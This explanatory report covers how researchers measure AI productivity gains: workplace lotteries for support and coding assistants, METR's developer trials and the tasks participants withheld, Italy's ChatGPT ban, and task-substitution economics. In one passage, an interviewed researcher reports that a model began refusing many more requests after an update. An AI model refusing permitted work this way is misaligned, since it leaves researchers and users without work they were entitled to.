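| Workers who received it, after and before (2.5 and 2.0) | 25% |
| After adjusting for month and office | 24% |
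| After also adjusting for each worker's usual level and growing experience | 15% |

The comparison in the last row is the same kind as the one between the two support teams in the first section, but it covers thousands of workers. The gain appeared in the first month and lasted, and several other statistical methods gave similar answers. However, when the researchers used the date a worker's team first got access instead of the worker's own date, the estimated gain was 0.55 chats an hour (about 28%) rather than 0.30. The company also ran a pilot lottery with around 50 workers. The effects looked similar, but the researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they had to compare the winners with everyone else.

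Average chat time fell by only 8.5%, but workers handled about 15% more chats per hour. They often conduct several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have helped them do so. Timing individual chats would have missed nearly half of the gain. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

For programmers, the largest evidence comes from three company lotteries. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, pooled trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer, which had given randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot. It then worked as an autocomplete for code. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks. The standard error, which measures how far chance could shift the estimate, was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is:

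26.1 ± 1.96 × 10.3 = 6% to 46%

Each trial was too noisy to support firm conclusions on its own. According to the business school MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the trials, and the researchers analysed the data. Two of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

A "task" in this study is a pull request, a package of code changes that a programmer submits to the team. Imas reports that developers with Copilot also ran 38% more builds, in which a computer assembles the program from its code, but that the share of builds that worked fell by 5.5 percentage points. The developers may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and then running builds to test them. That is a reasonable way to program, but it makes the number of builds a poor measure of useful output.

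Microsoft also held a lottery for licences to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant that British civil servants tried. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months each between September 2023 and October 2024. They measured working time from the logs of Microsoft's programs instead of asking people to estimate it. Workers who won a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of an earlier average of 11.7. That is about 15 minutes a day on email alone, whereas the civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day across all their work. Meeting time did not change, even though people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about three days sooner, but they did not finish other documents sooner.

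Logs can also mismeasure the time people spend on email. The software counts a gap of less than 15 minutes between emails as email time, so a person who checks the inbox every ten minutes is recorded as spending all day on it. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, which could lower the measured time even if they read as much as before. The logs also don't record what people wrote or whether it was any good. Dillon and most of her co-authors worked for Microsoft, which sells the product, although the lottery limits how much that could distort the comparison.

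### When only some people use the tool

Dillon and colleagues estimate that workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week on email, compared with 1.3 hours for all workers who won a licence by lottery. Both estimates rely on that lottery, which did not control who used Copilot. About a tenth of the winners never opened it, and some of the losers obtained a licence anyway.

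An invented company shows how to get from one figure to the other. It offers an assistant to a randomly chosen half of its staff. Of those, 60% use it. In the other half, 20% use it anyway, perhaps through a personal account. The half with the offer produces 8% more. Suppose that using the assistant raises a person's output by E, and that the offer does nothing for people who ignore it:

Gain in the half with the offer = 0.6 × E

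Gain in the other half = 0.2 × E

Difference = (0.6 − 0.2) × E = 8%, so E = 8% ÷ 0.4 = 20%

Researchers call the 8% the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of offering the tool. The 20% is the local average treatment effect, which is the effect on the 40% of staff who use the tool because of the offer. The experiment provides no estimate for the 20% of staff who would use it regardless, or for the 40% who ignore it even when they have it. A manager who makes everyone use the tool therefore cannot count on a 20% gain, since the people who ignored it may have had good reasons.

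Comparing users with non-users directly would bring back selection bias. Dividing 8% by 0.6 gives about 13%, which is too low because some of the comparison group were also using the assistant. The uncertainty grows in the same proportion as the estimate, so if the 8% has a margin of 5 points either way, the 20% has a margin of 12.5 points.

The calculation fails if the offer changes output other than through use of Copilot, for example because it comes with a useful training day. It also depends on how researchers define use. The 3.6 hours rests on the assumption that Copilot saved no time for people who used it in fewer than half of the weeks. If it saved them some time, the figure for regular users is too high.

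*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed four weeks of a trial in early 2024 in which Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, gave 2,895 of 5,940 support workers an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. On an average day, workers used its text in 29% of their chats. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, while using it shortened them by 4.1%. Results did not change for workers who had access but never used the assistant, which supports the assumption that access had no effect unless workers used it.

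### Trials with agents

The studies so far have tested tools that suggest text or code to a person. The literature review in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) lists only studies of autocomplete and chat tools. Trials of agents are now appearing, but they test agents that are already old.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Alibaba lottery, from August 2024, which gave 302 of 647 support workers an agent that talked to customers and resolved standard problems by itself. Each worker supervised the agent, could take over at any point, and kept answering other customers by hand. Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the study were standard enough for the agent. Those chats became 16.8% shorter. Customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale, but came back with the same problem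 about as often as before.

Across all chats, average length fell by 3.2%. The chats that workers still handled by hand became 1.8% shorter and earned slightly better ratings, apparently because workers could give them more attention. Since these were 94% of chats, they account for more than half of the total reduction. If Alibaba had randomised chats instead of workers, the hand-answered chats would have been the comparison group, and the researchers would have missed this gain.

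The researchers also matched the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled alone. This evidence is weaker than the lottery's because the chats did not go wrong at random.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Length | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |
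| Software called in the worker for a technical problem | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change |
| Software called in the worker for a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower |

Workers put less effort into the chats with frustrated customers, sending fewer messages and proposing fewer solutions. So even when chats take less time on average, some customers can wait longer and get worse service. But chat length probably understates the labour that the agent saved, because when it finished a chat alone, the customer still spent a few minutes on it while the worker may have spent almost none.

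Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired people with either an AI agent or another person to make adverts. People working with an agent each produced about 50% more adverts than people in human pairs. Part of that difference may come from the time human pairs spend discussing and agreeing on their work. The figure doesn't measure how much an agent adds for someone who would otherwise work alone.

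Finishing a first version faster can also slow later work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short generic examples. The agent group finished faster and more accurately, but understood its own code much less. When all the students then had to extend their games with only the chatbot, the agent group did not do much better than the others, despite starting from better code. Working programmers would usually still have the agent when extending their code, so this drawback matters most when the agent is unavailable or gets stuck.

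Longer trials are under way. One, which runs until July 2027, lets employees of a large consulting firm create and train their own AI coworkers, according to *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public register of experiments.

### How far the results carry to other workplaces

Experiments can overstate how much LLMs help with a whole job, because the tasks that are easiest to study tend to suit LLMs. Researchers need a task that they can give to every participant, that takes an hour or two, and that can be graded, which tends to mean a self-contained piece of writing or analysis. Support chats are also a favourable case, because companies record them and the same problems recur. Much office work is less suitable. Imas points out that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for code reviews and sit in meetings.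 Laboratory experiments can also understate the gains, because participants must do the task they are given, whereas people at work can learn which tasks to give the AI and which to keep.

Short trials miss effects that take time to develop, such as learning. At the software company, workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant. When the system broke down, people who had been using it were still more productive than before they got it, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that they had learned from it. AI help can also reduce learning. Imas describes an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which 52 engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help were barely faster, and scored 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for the others. The two results are compatible, because the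 support workers saw examples of good answers all day, while the engineers who scored lowest had handed the work over to the AI.

Use of a tool also changes over a trial. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot lottery, 55% of the winners used it at first and about 37% in the last two months, but at Alibaba use of the assistant rose over the four weeks. A two-week trial would have overstated lasting use of Copilot and understated it for Alibaba's assistant.

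Laboratory participants know they are there to use AI and often practise first. Merali rejected about 90% of applicants and gave the rest a supervised practice run. Employees who get a licence while doing their usual work behave differently. In the Copilot trial, average weekly use among lottery winners ranged from 6% to 75% across the 66 firms, and the firm a person worked for predicted use better than the kind of work they did. These firms had volunteered to try the product early, so use elsewhere might be even lower. A company that trains its staff well may get closer to the laboratory figure.

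Quality scores are harder to compare than times. On the shoe questions, human graders scored consultants with GPT-4 and the prompting guide 1.48 points higher than unaided consultants, a gain of 34% over the unaided score of 4.4. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the same answers, the gain was 1.35 points, but this was 19% because GPT-4 had given the unaided consultants 7.1. A percentage gain in quality depends on the grader's baseline score and should not be multiplied by a percentage gain in speed.

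Customer ratings have a similar weakness. In the Alibaba assistant trial, ratings rose, but the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not fall. Customers may have valued faster and friendlier service, which is a real benefit. However, they rated only about 15% of chats.

Novices gained more than experts in most of these trials. At the software company, the less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30% more chats per hour, while the best workers became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. At Alibaba, the top fifth of workers received lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers had to return. In an experiment in Argentina that Imas summarises, AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people. The average gain therefore depends on who is in the trial. Ni and colleagues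 studied only workers with less than a year in the job, so a company with long-serving staff should expect a smaller gain than they found.

One exception is Google's internal trial of coding tools, also in Imas's review, which found larger gains among experienced developers, possibly because they were better at checking the output. Regression to the mean can also explain part of the apparent advantage for weaker performers. The BCG consultants who scored worst on the first task improved most with GPT-4, but some of them had probably scored below their usual level and would have improved anyway. To remove that effect, researchers have to compare them with equally low scorers who had no AI.

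Trials inside one company also assume that giving a tool to one employee does not affect the others, which is rarely quite true. Workers with the tool may pass good answers on to colleagues without it, which raises the comparison group's output and makes the tool look less useful than it is. But when both groups serve the same queue, workers with the tool may answer more of the waiting customers and leave fewer for the others, whose output then falls. The gap between the groups then exaggerates what the company would gain by giving everyone the tool, because the number of customers to serve would stay the same.

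In the Copilot lottery, the typical worker had only one close colleague with a licence. Dillon and colleagues suggest this is one reason email changed and meetings did not, since people can reorganise their own inbox but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. They found no clear difference for workers with more licensed colleagues, but even in those teams only 37% of colleagues had a licence on average. Trials that randomise whole firms could test whether an office where everyone has a licence would hold fewer meetings.

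## Why a comparison group without AI is getting harder to find

A randomised trial of AI needs people who will do part of their work without it. By late 2025, METR was having trouble finding enough programmers who would. It had begun a second trial that August, with newer tools and more developers, to see whether AI still slowed experts down as it had in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and explained why they did not trust them.

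### METR's second trial

Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new recruits came from a wider mix of projects, including some small or recently started ones. METR used the same method as in the first trial but cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
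|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | 15% less to 9% more |

Both new intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with participants and calls its own data very weak evidence of the size of the change.

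Some of the difference between the trials' results may not be due to better tools. An outside reanalysis of the first trial, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that results vary as much across repeated trials of AI as they do in medicine and economics. If so, another trial with the same early-2025 tools could have found a large slowdown or a large speed-up.

METR's main worry was that some developers and tasks were missing from its study. During 2025 many open-source developers took up agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and more than before refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Another compared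 working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The lower pay probably made both problems worse, though METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more.

Some developers also abandoned tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers gave up mostly on the slowest tasks, the remaining no-AI tasks were unusually quick, which makes AI's advantage look smaller than it was.

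AI agents have made it hard to log how long a task takes. Suppose an agent spends an hour fixing a bug while the developer writes documentation for something else. The developer spends another ten minutes instructing the agent and checking the fix. Fixing the bug by hand would have taken 50 minutes. AI appears to have made the job take 40% longer if the developer logs all 70 minutes, but to have cut the time by 80% if the developer logs only the ten. Both are reasonable ways to follow an instruction to record the time spent on a task, because that instruction assumes people do one task at a time.

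Developers also told METR that the work they finished with and without AI sometimes differed in quality or in how many tests and notes they wrote. That could bias the result in either direction, since a developer might use the time AI saves to test more thoroughly, or might accept worse code to finish sooner.

### What withheld tasks do to the average

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40.

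Average over all tasks = (60 × 10% + 40 × 50%) ÷ 100 = 26%

The developer dislikes doing the second kind by hand and submits only half of them, so 80 tasks enter the trial.

Average over submitted tasks = (60 × 10% + 20 × 50%) ÷ 80 = 20%

The coin flip assigns those 80 tasks fairly, and 20% is the correct gain for them. Adding more developers who behaved this way would not bring the figure closer to 26%. If the developer kept back all 40 of the tasks that AI helps with most, the trial would find a gain of 10%. The trial would also understate the gain if the people who gain most from AI refused to take part.

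Nobody knows how many tasks METR's trial missed. The 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least one task. METR believes that only a minority of tasks and developers were affected, which limits the bias, and that its figures probably understate the true gain. But the missing developers include the most active users of AI, who may matter most to a company trying to learn what the tools can do.

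METR published its data, so outsiders can look for signs of the missing gains among the tasks that remain. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger's reanalysis, TFD (2026) puts the average time saving at 6% overall. The saving was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The developer whom AI helped most saved an estimated 25%. These differences are in the direction METR expected, but they are rough, since TFD reports no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger gap.

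To allow roughly for the missing work, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were absent and that these resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which raised the estimated time saving to about 20%. Half is probably too many, given METR's view that a minority were missing. But a task cut from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, far more than any in the sample, so even the best observed cases may understate the savings on the withheld ones. TFD does not present 20% as a best guess, and the data cannot confirm it because a trial collects no data on tasks that never enter it.

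### Tools that change faster than studies finish

Even a trial with willing participants takes months to run and write up. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools 14 studies of programmers' productivity, all published between 2022 and 2025. By the time it appeared in May, programmers had better tools than the ones those studies tested.

The Remote Labor Index illustrates how much can change in that time. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the index and reported that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A company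 that began a trial with the best agent of October 2025 and published its results a year later would have been describing a tool far less capable on this kind of work than the ones its readers had.

Scoring agents for the index also doesn't require anyone to work without AI, because the professional's version already exists. But the index measures what an agent does alone. An agent that fails a project may still save a person hours on parts of it, and when an agent succeeds, somebody has to specify the job and check the result. Managers can therefore learn from the index that old trials are out of date, but not what a new trial would find.

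AI tools also change during a study. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of people using LLMs, in fields from software engineering to biosecurity. One, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, found that a model had begun refusing many more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the group without AI stays fair, but the result covers a mix of two versions. If people join the study at different times, some will have used mostly the old version and others mostly the new one, and the researchers may not know who used which.

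Model developers could keep a fixed version available until a study ends, as some interviewees proposed. Researchers would then get a clean measurement of a tool that most people had stopped using. They could rerun an automatic test on the next model, but to repeat the study they would need new participants.

Participants may also get far more from the same tool after six months' practice than they did as beginners. A trial of today's users therefore measures the tool's effect at their current skill level, not its effect once a workforce has learned to use it. Paskov and colleagues report that readers often confuse the two. A company buying licences for the next three years wants to know the second effect, which a short trial can't measure.

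### Designs that ask less of the people without AI

METR listed several ways to continue after its second trial. Each fixes one weakness by accepting another.

In a laboratory design, researchers choose the task, so participants can't hold back the tasks AI would help with most, but the researchers have to guess which tasks matter. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, also set the task but gave every participant AI. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4).

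Few people will refuse to take part in a trial that offers them one good model or another. But the 1.8 is a gain over Opus 4.6, so it does not measure how much either model helps a person working alone. If Opus 4.6 were known to make people twice as fast on this task, the combined gain would be 3.6, but measuring that factor of two would again require people working without AI. A single task that has a clear score and rewards repeated attempts is also a narrow sample of research work. Still, the comparison between two models is the relevant one for a company that already uses LLMs and is deciding whether to pay for a better one.

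Another option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, and those assigned to AI can organise their whole day around it. But a developer who refuses to do half their work without AI is even less likely to agree to do all of it that way, so more developers decline to take part.

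The result is also less precise. When chance assigns tasks, each developer works both ways, and differences between fast and slow developers largely cancel out. When it assigns people, those differences stay in the comparison. Suppose 56 developers take part, 28 in each group, and their usual speeds vary with a standard deviation of 30%. The margin of error is then about:

1.96 × 30% × √(2/28) = 16 percentage points

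Researchers could not distinguish a real gain of 15% from no gain. They can reduce the margin of error by recording each person's speed before the trial, but only if they can find a period before the person started using AI.

People assigned to work without AI may also use it secretly. Anyone with a phone can use an LLM, whereas patients in a drug trial's comparison group usually cannot get the drug elsewhere, as one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out. Trial organisers block websites, hand out restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to cheating and the analysts can leave out their data. Paying people for good results makes the trial more like real work, but also gives those without AI a reason to cheat.

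The problem quickly gets worse as use spreads. In the earlier example, an invented company offered an assistant to half its staff, and a 20% gain for users showed up as a difference of only 8% between the halves. If use rises to 95% in the half that was offered the assistant and 80% in the other half, the difference falls to 0.15 × 20% = 3%, although the assistant is as useful as before. Dividing that 3% by 0.15 recovers the 20% gain, but it also widens a margin of error of 5 points to 33.

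Shorter and better-paid trials deal with refusals more directly. A developer who would not give up AI for half of several months' work might give it up for two days at a good rate. The budget limits the size of such a trial. If 800 tasks took two hours each, paying for them would cost $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. A short trial leaves less time for the model to be updated or for tips to pass between the groups, but it also leaves less time for people to learn to use the tool well, and it ends before anyone has to maintain the code.

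In a staggered rollout, people in the comparison group only have to wait for the tool. Companies usually cannot give a new tool to everyone at once, so forming this group takes little extra effort. Researchers can also compare whole firms that started using AI at different times. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 through records from a company that tracks engineering teams' work. They compared changes at firms that adopted AI coding tools early with changes at firms that adopted later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code.

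Because firms are not randomly assigned to adopt the tools, the design assumes that early and late adopters would have developed alike without them. Chen and Stratton argue that firms take very different lengths of time over security checks, legal approval and pilots, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast they are growing. But a firm that gets software through legal review quickly may be quick at other things as well. The figure also includes programmers who never used the tool their firm had bought, which lowers the average. Once the last firms adopt, no firms without the tools remain for comparison, so studies of later rollouts can only compare a new tool with the one before it.

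### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Researchers can sometimes find a comparison group when an outside event cuts off access to AI. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late April. Developers elsewhere in Europe kept their access, so researchers could compare the change in Italian developers' public activity on GitHub with the change in other countries over the same days. Nobody had chosen to go without ChatGPT, so this comparison avoided the selection problem that METR faced.

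Kreitmeir and Raschky published their first results on Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban within three weeks of its start, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over a longer period.

| Study | Developers | Period | Change in Italy relative to the other countries |
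|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days before and two after | Software releases down about 50%, total activity unchanged |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, revised | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No clear change in overall output; less experienced users produced more |
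| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4% |

The 50% fall was the most striking figure and the weakest. It covered only releases, the finished versions that developers publish for others to download, by users who listed an organisation on their profile. About 2.4% of those users published a release on an average day, so halving that rate meant about one fewer user in a hundred published one. The effect was gone by the third working day.

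The two later studies found opposite results for beginners. In the revised study, users with newer accounts were about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day after losing ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the chatbot of 2023 had been giving beginners faulty code whose errors they could not spot, or distracting them. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners' output benefited most from having ChatGPT. They argue that a few days are too short to judge, because software work runs in cycles of design, coding and testing. Both findings could be right if beginners did better on their own for a few days and then got stuck more often, but neither study tests that. The longer study is the better guide to lasting effects, though a longer window leaves more time for other changes in Italy to affect the results.

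Many Italians got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped in the days after it. Other tools, including GitHub Copilot, stayed available. The studies also counted every active developer, whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT. The share who had been using it is unknown, but if it was a third in the longest study, and all of them obeyed the ban, a 6.4% overall fall would mean that each user lost about 19%.

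The drop in output during a ban or an outage is also an unreliable measure of what an LLM added. It can overstate the gain, because people who have built their habits around the tool may work more slowly without it than they did before they had it. It can also understate the gain, because people keep what they have learned. The support workers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied were more productive during outages of their assistant than before they had it. The sudden loss is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to cancel its licences, but measuring how much LLMs have added since 2022 requires a workforce that never had them, and among programmers that group is disappearing.

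## Why time saved on tasks is not the same as value

Even with a perfect comparison group and exact measurements of the time AI saves on each task, researchers could not tell how much more a worker's output is worth, because people choose different work once some of it becomes quicker. A programmer who can get a chart in ten minutes will ask for charts that were never worth an afternoon's work. This shift towards tasks that AI has made quicker is called task substitution. It means two people can time the same worker accurately and report very different gains, if one times the tasks the worker used to do and the other times the tasks the worker does now.

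### Three gains from the same tool

In a May 2026 note, METR separates three gains that productivity claims often mix up. METR defines old tasks as those a person would do on a typical day without AI, such as a working day in 2021, and new tasks as those the same person chooses once AI is available, including any they still do by hand.

Speed gain on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with AI

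Speed gain on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI ÷ time they take with AI

Value gain = value of a day's work with AI ÷ value of a day's work without it

For someone who divides their time well, the three come in a fixed order:

Speed gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ speed gain on new tasks

In an example from METR, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and making four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then doubles the speed of code changes but doesn't speed up the documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now finishes four documents and eight code changes.

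Old tasks: (4 + 4) ÷ (4 + 2) = 8 ÷ 6, a gain of 33%

New tasks: (4 + 8) ÷ (4 + 4) = 12 ÷ 8, a gain of 50%

Calculating the value gain requires deciding what a mix of documents and code changes is worth. METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of changes and takes the square root. Under that rule, a day with many changes and hardly any documents is worth little, and splitting the hours evenly is always best.

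Value: √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) = 5.66 ÷ 4, a gain of 41%

The value gain would lie between 33% and 50% under many other rules too. With AI, the engineer could finish the old day's work in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same, producing 33% more of everything. If the engineer picks a different mix, it must be worth at least as much, so the value gain is at least 33%. Before AI, the new mix of four documents and eight changes would have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have produced two-thirds of it in an eight-hour day. The engineer chose the old mix instead, so the old mix must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, and the value gain is at most 50%.

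Statisticians face the same problem when they measure the cost of living, because the answer depends on whether they price the shopping basket people used to buy or the one they buy now. METR credits the inequality to Konüs, who worked it out in 1924 for prices. For the engineer, hours correspond to income, and the time a task needs corresponds to its price.

The range widens quickly as AI gets better at some tasks than at others. Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and making code changes. A document still takes one hour, but a code change that used to take five hours now takes one. The engineer used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a code change per day, and now finishes four of each.

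| | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed gain on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value gain | 41% | 124% |
| Speed gain on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

Workers who report time savings are usually thinking of the new tasks, which would explain why respondents to METR's 2026 survey reported larger gains in speed than in value.

### When the order breaks down

The inequality depends on the engineer knowing how much AI helps with each task. METR's early-2025 trial showed how wrong such beliefs can be. Suppose the engineer thinks AI doubles the speed of coding, when it lengthens each code change from an hour to 75 minutes. The old day's work would now take nine hours instead of eight, an 11% loss of speed. Because of the mistaken belief, the engineer cuts document time to two hours and codes for six, finishing two documents and 4.8 code changes. That work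 would have taken 6.8 hours by hand, so the loss of speed on the new mix of tasks is 15%. By the square-root rule, the value of the day's work falls by 23%, more than either loss of speed.

The argument also holds only if 33% more of everything is worth 33% more. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), METR's mathematical companion to the note, spells out this condition. If a manager needs only four documents a day, extra ones add little, and the value gain can be smaller than the speed gain on the old tasks.

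METR gives other reasons why people may not divide their time as the argument requires. They may use a tool heavily now because they expect to get better at it, and employers find it hard to give staff an incentive to produce as much value as possible. Kwa (2026), in an analysis that infers researchers' gains from lines of code, adds that coding with AI may be fun. The boundaries between tasks are also partly a matter of opinion, so two careful people could divide the same day into different tasks and calculate different gains.

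### Cadillac tasks

The speed gain on new tasks overstates value most when people do those tasks only because AI has made them quick. METR calls these Cadillac tasks. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares AI to cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota. A Toyota driver who switches gets a better car, but does not gain the full difference between the old prices, because they were never willing to pay it.

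Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app on the first attempt. Earlier tools had also made apps quicker to build, but not by enough to justify the effort. Work that would once have taken him months now took minutes. Yet he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that he did not value them very highly.

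The same reasoning gives rough limits on the value of any task that people have newly taken up. If an engineer left a code change undone when it needed five hours, but makes it now that it needs one, the change is worth between one and five hours of the engineer's time. A speed gain measured on the new tasks counts the full four-hour difference as a benefit, while one measured on the old tasks leaves the change out. For an app that now takes an afternoon instead of three months, the limits are too far apart to be much help.

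### From chat logs to a national figure

Companies that run LLMs can estimate time savings from their own usage records without recruiting participants. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory did this in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). They had Claude read 100,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service and estimate how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

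Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They weighted each task by its share of the occupation's working time, which Claude again estimated, and by the occupation's share of US wages. They assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. They calculated that if the whole country adopted current AI over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, roughly doubling the recent growth rate.

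METR condenses the calculation into one line. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of working time, weighted by wages, and do them five times as fast:

Gain ≈ 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

METR describes this as a gain of roughly 17%. Spread over ten years, it is about 1.8% a year.

The formula comes from Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When people become slightly more efficient at one task, total output rises by the size of that improvement multiplied by the task's share of the total. If a task takes 11% of working time and becomes 1% faster, output rises by 0.11%. The formula can leave out how people rearrange their day in response, because the benefit of doing so after such a small change is negligible.

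A fivefold speed-up can be broken into about 162 successive speed-ups of 1%, since 1.01 to the power of 162 is about 5. If each adds 0.11%, they add up to about 18%, and the logarithm is a shortcut for that sum. However, each step adds 0.11% only if the task still takes 11% of people's time after the earlier steps. Tamkin and McCrory therefore had to assume that people do 1% more of a task whenever it becomes 1% quicker.

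Cunningham calculated how much the answer changes without that assumption. In his example, AI makes a person five times faster at a group of tasks that takes 10% of their time. The result depends on how easily more of that work can replace other work, and on whether the 10% is the share before or after AI arrived.

| Can the sped-up work replace other work? | Output gain if 10% is the share before AI | Output gain if 10% is the share after AI |
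|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8.7% | 40% |
| With difficulty | 12% | 26% |
| Enough to keep its share of time constant | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Easily | 40% | 8.7% |

The columns mirror each other because people divide their time differently once AI speeds up some of their work. If the faster work easily replaces other work, people do much more of it, so its share of their time has grown from about 2% to 10% today, and AI at first helped with only a small part of the day. If the faster work can't replace other work, its share has shrunk from about 36% to 10%. When AI makes half of a person's work only 10% faster, all four assumptions give a gain of about 5%. The theorem works well for modest tools but badly for the large speed-ups that LLM companies report.

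### Substitution hidden inside a category

METR thinks Tamkin and McCrory's figure is more likely too high than too low, because each O*NET entry covers many different tasks. One entry, for example, covers preparing invoices, reports, memos and letters. O*NET also describes jobs as they were before AI, which by itself might make the figure too low.

Suppose a secretary spends an hour a day writing delicate letters that AI cannot speed up. After AI arrives, the secretary spends half an hour on letters and the other half on background memos that nobody used to ask for, which AI makes five times as fast to write. Only the memos appear in the chat logs. Document writing still takes an hour a day, so the calculation applies the fivefold speed-up to the whole hour. The real gain is the value of the memos minus the value of the letters the secretary no longer has time to write. METR points out that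 with enough substitution of this kind, there can be an enormous speed-up in the logs and almost no gain in value.

People also tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it is good at, so the logged tasks probably speed up more than similar tasks that people do by hand would. And the logs don't record what users do after they close the chat. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes in the chat plus 20 minutes of checking afterwards, the time saving falls from 80% to 58%, and METR's one-line calculation gives a gain of about 9.5% instead of 17%.

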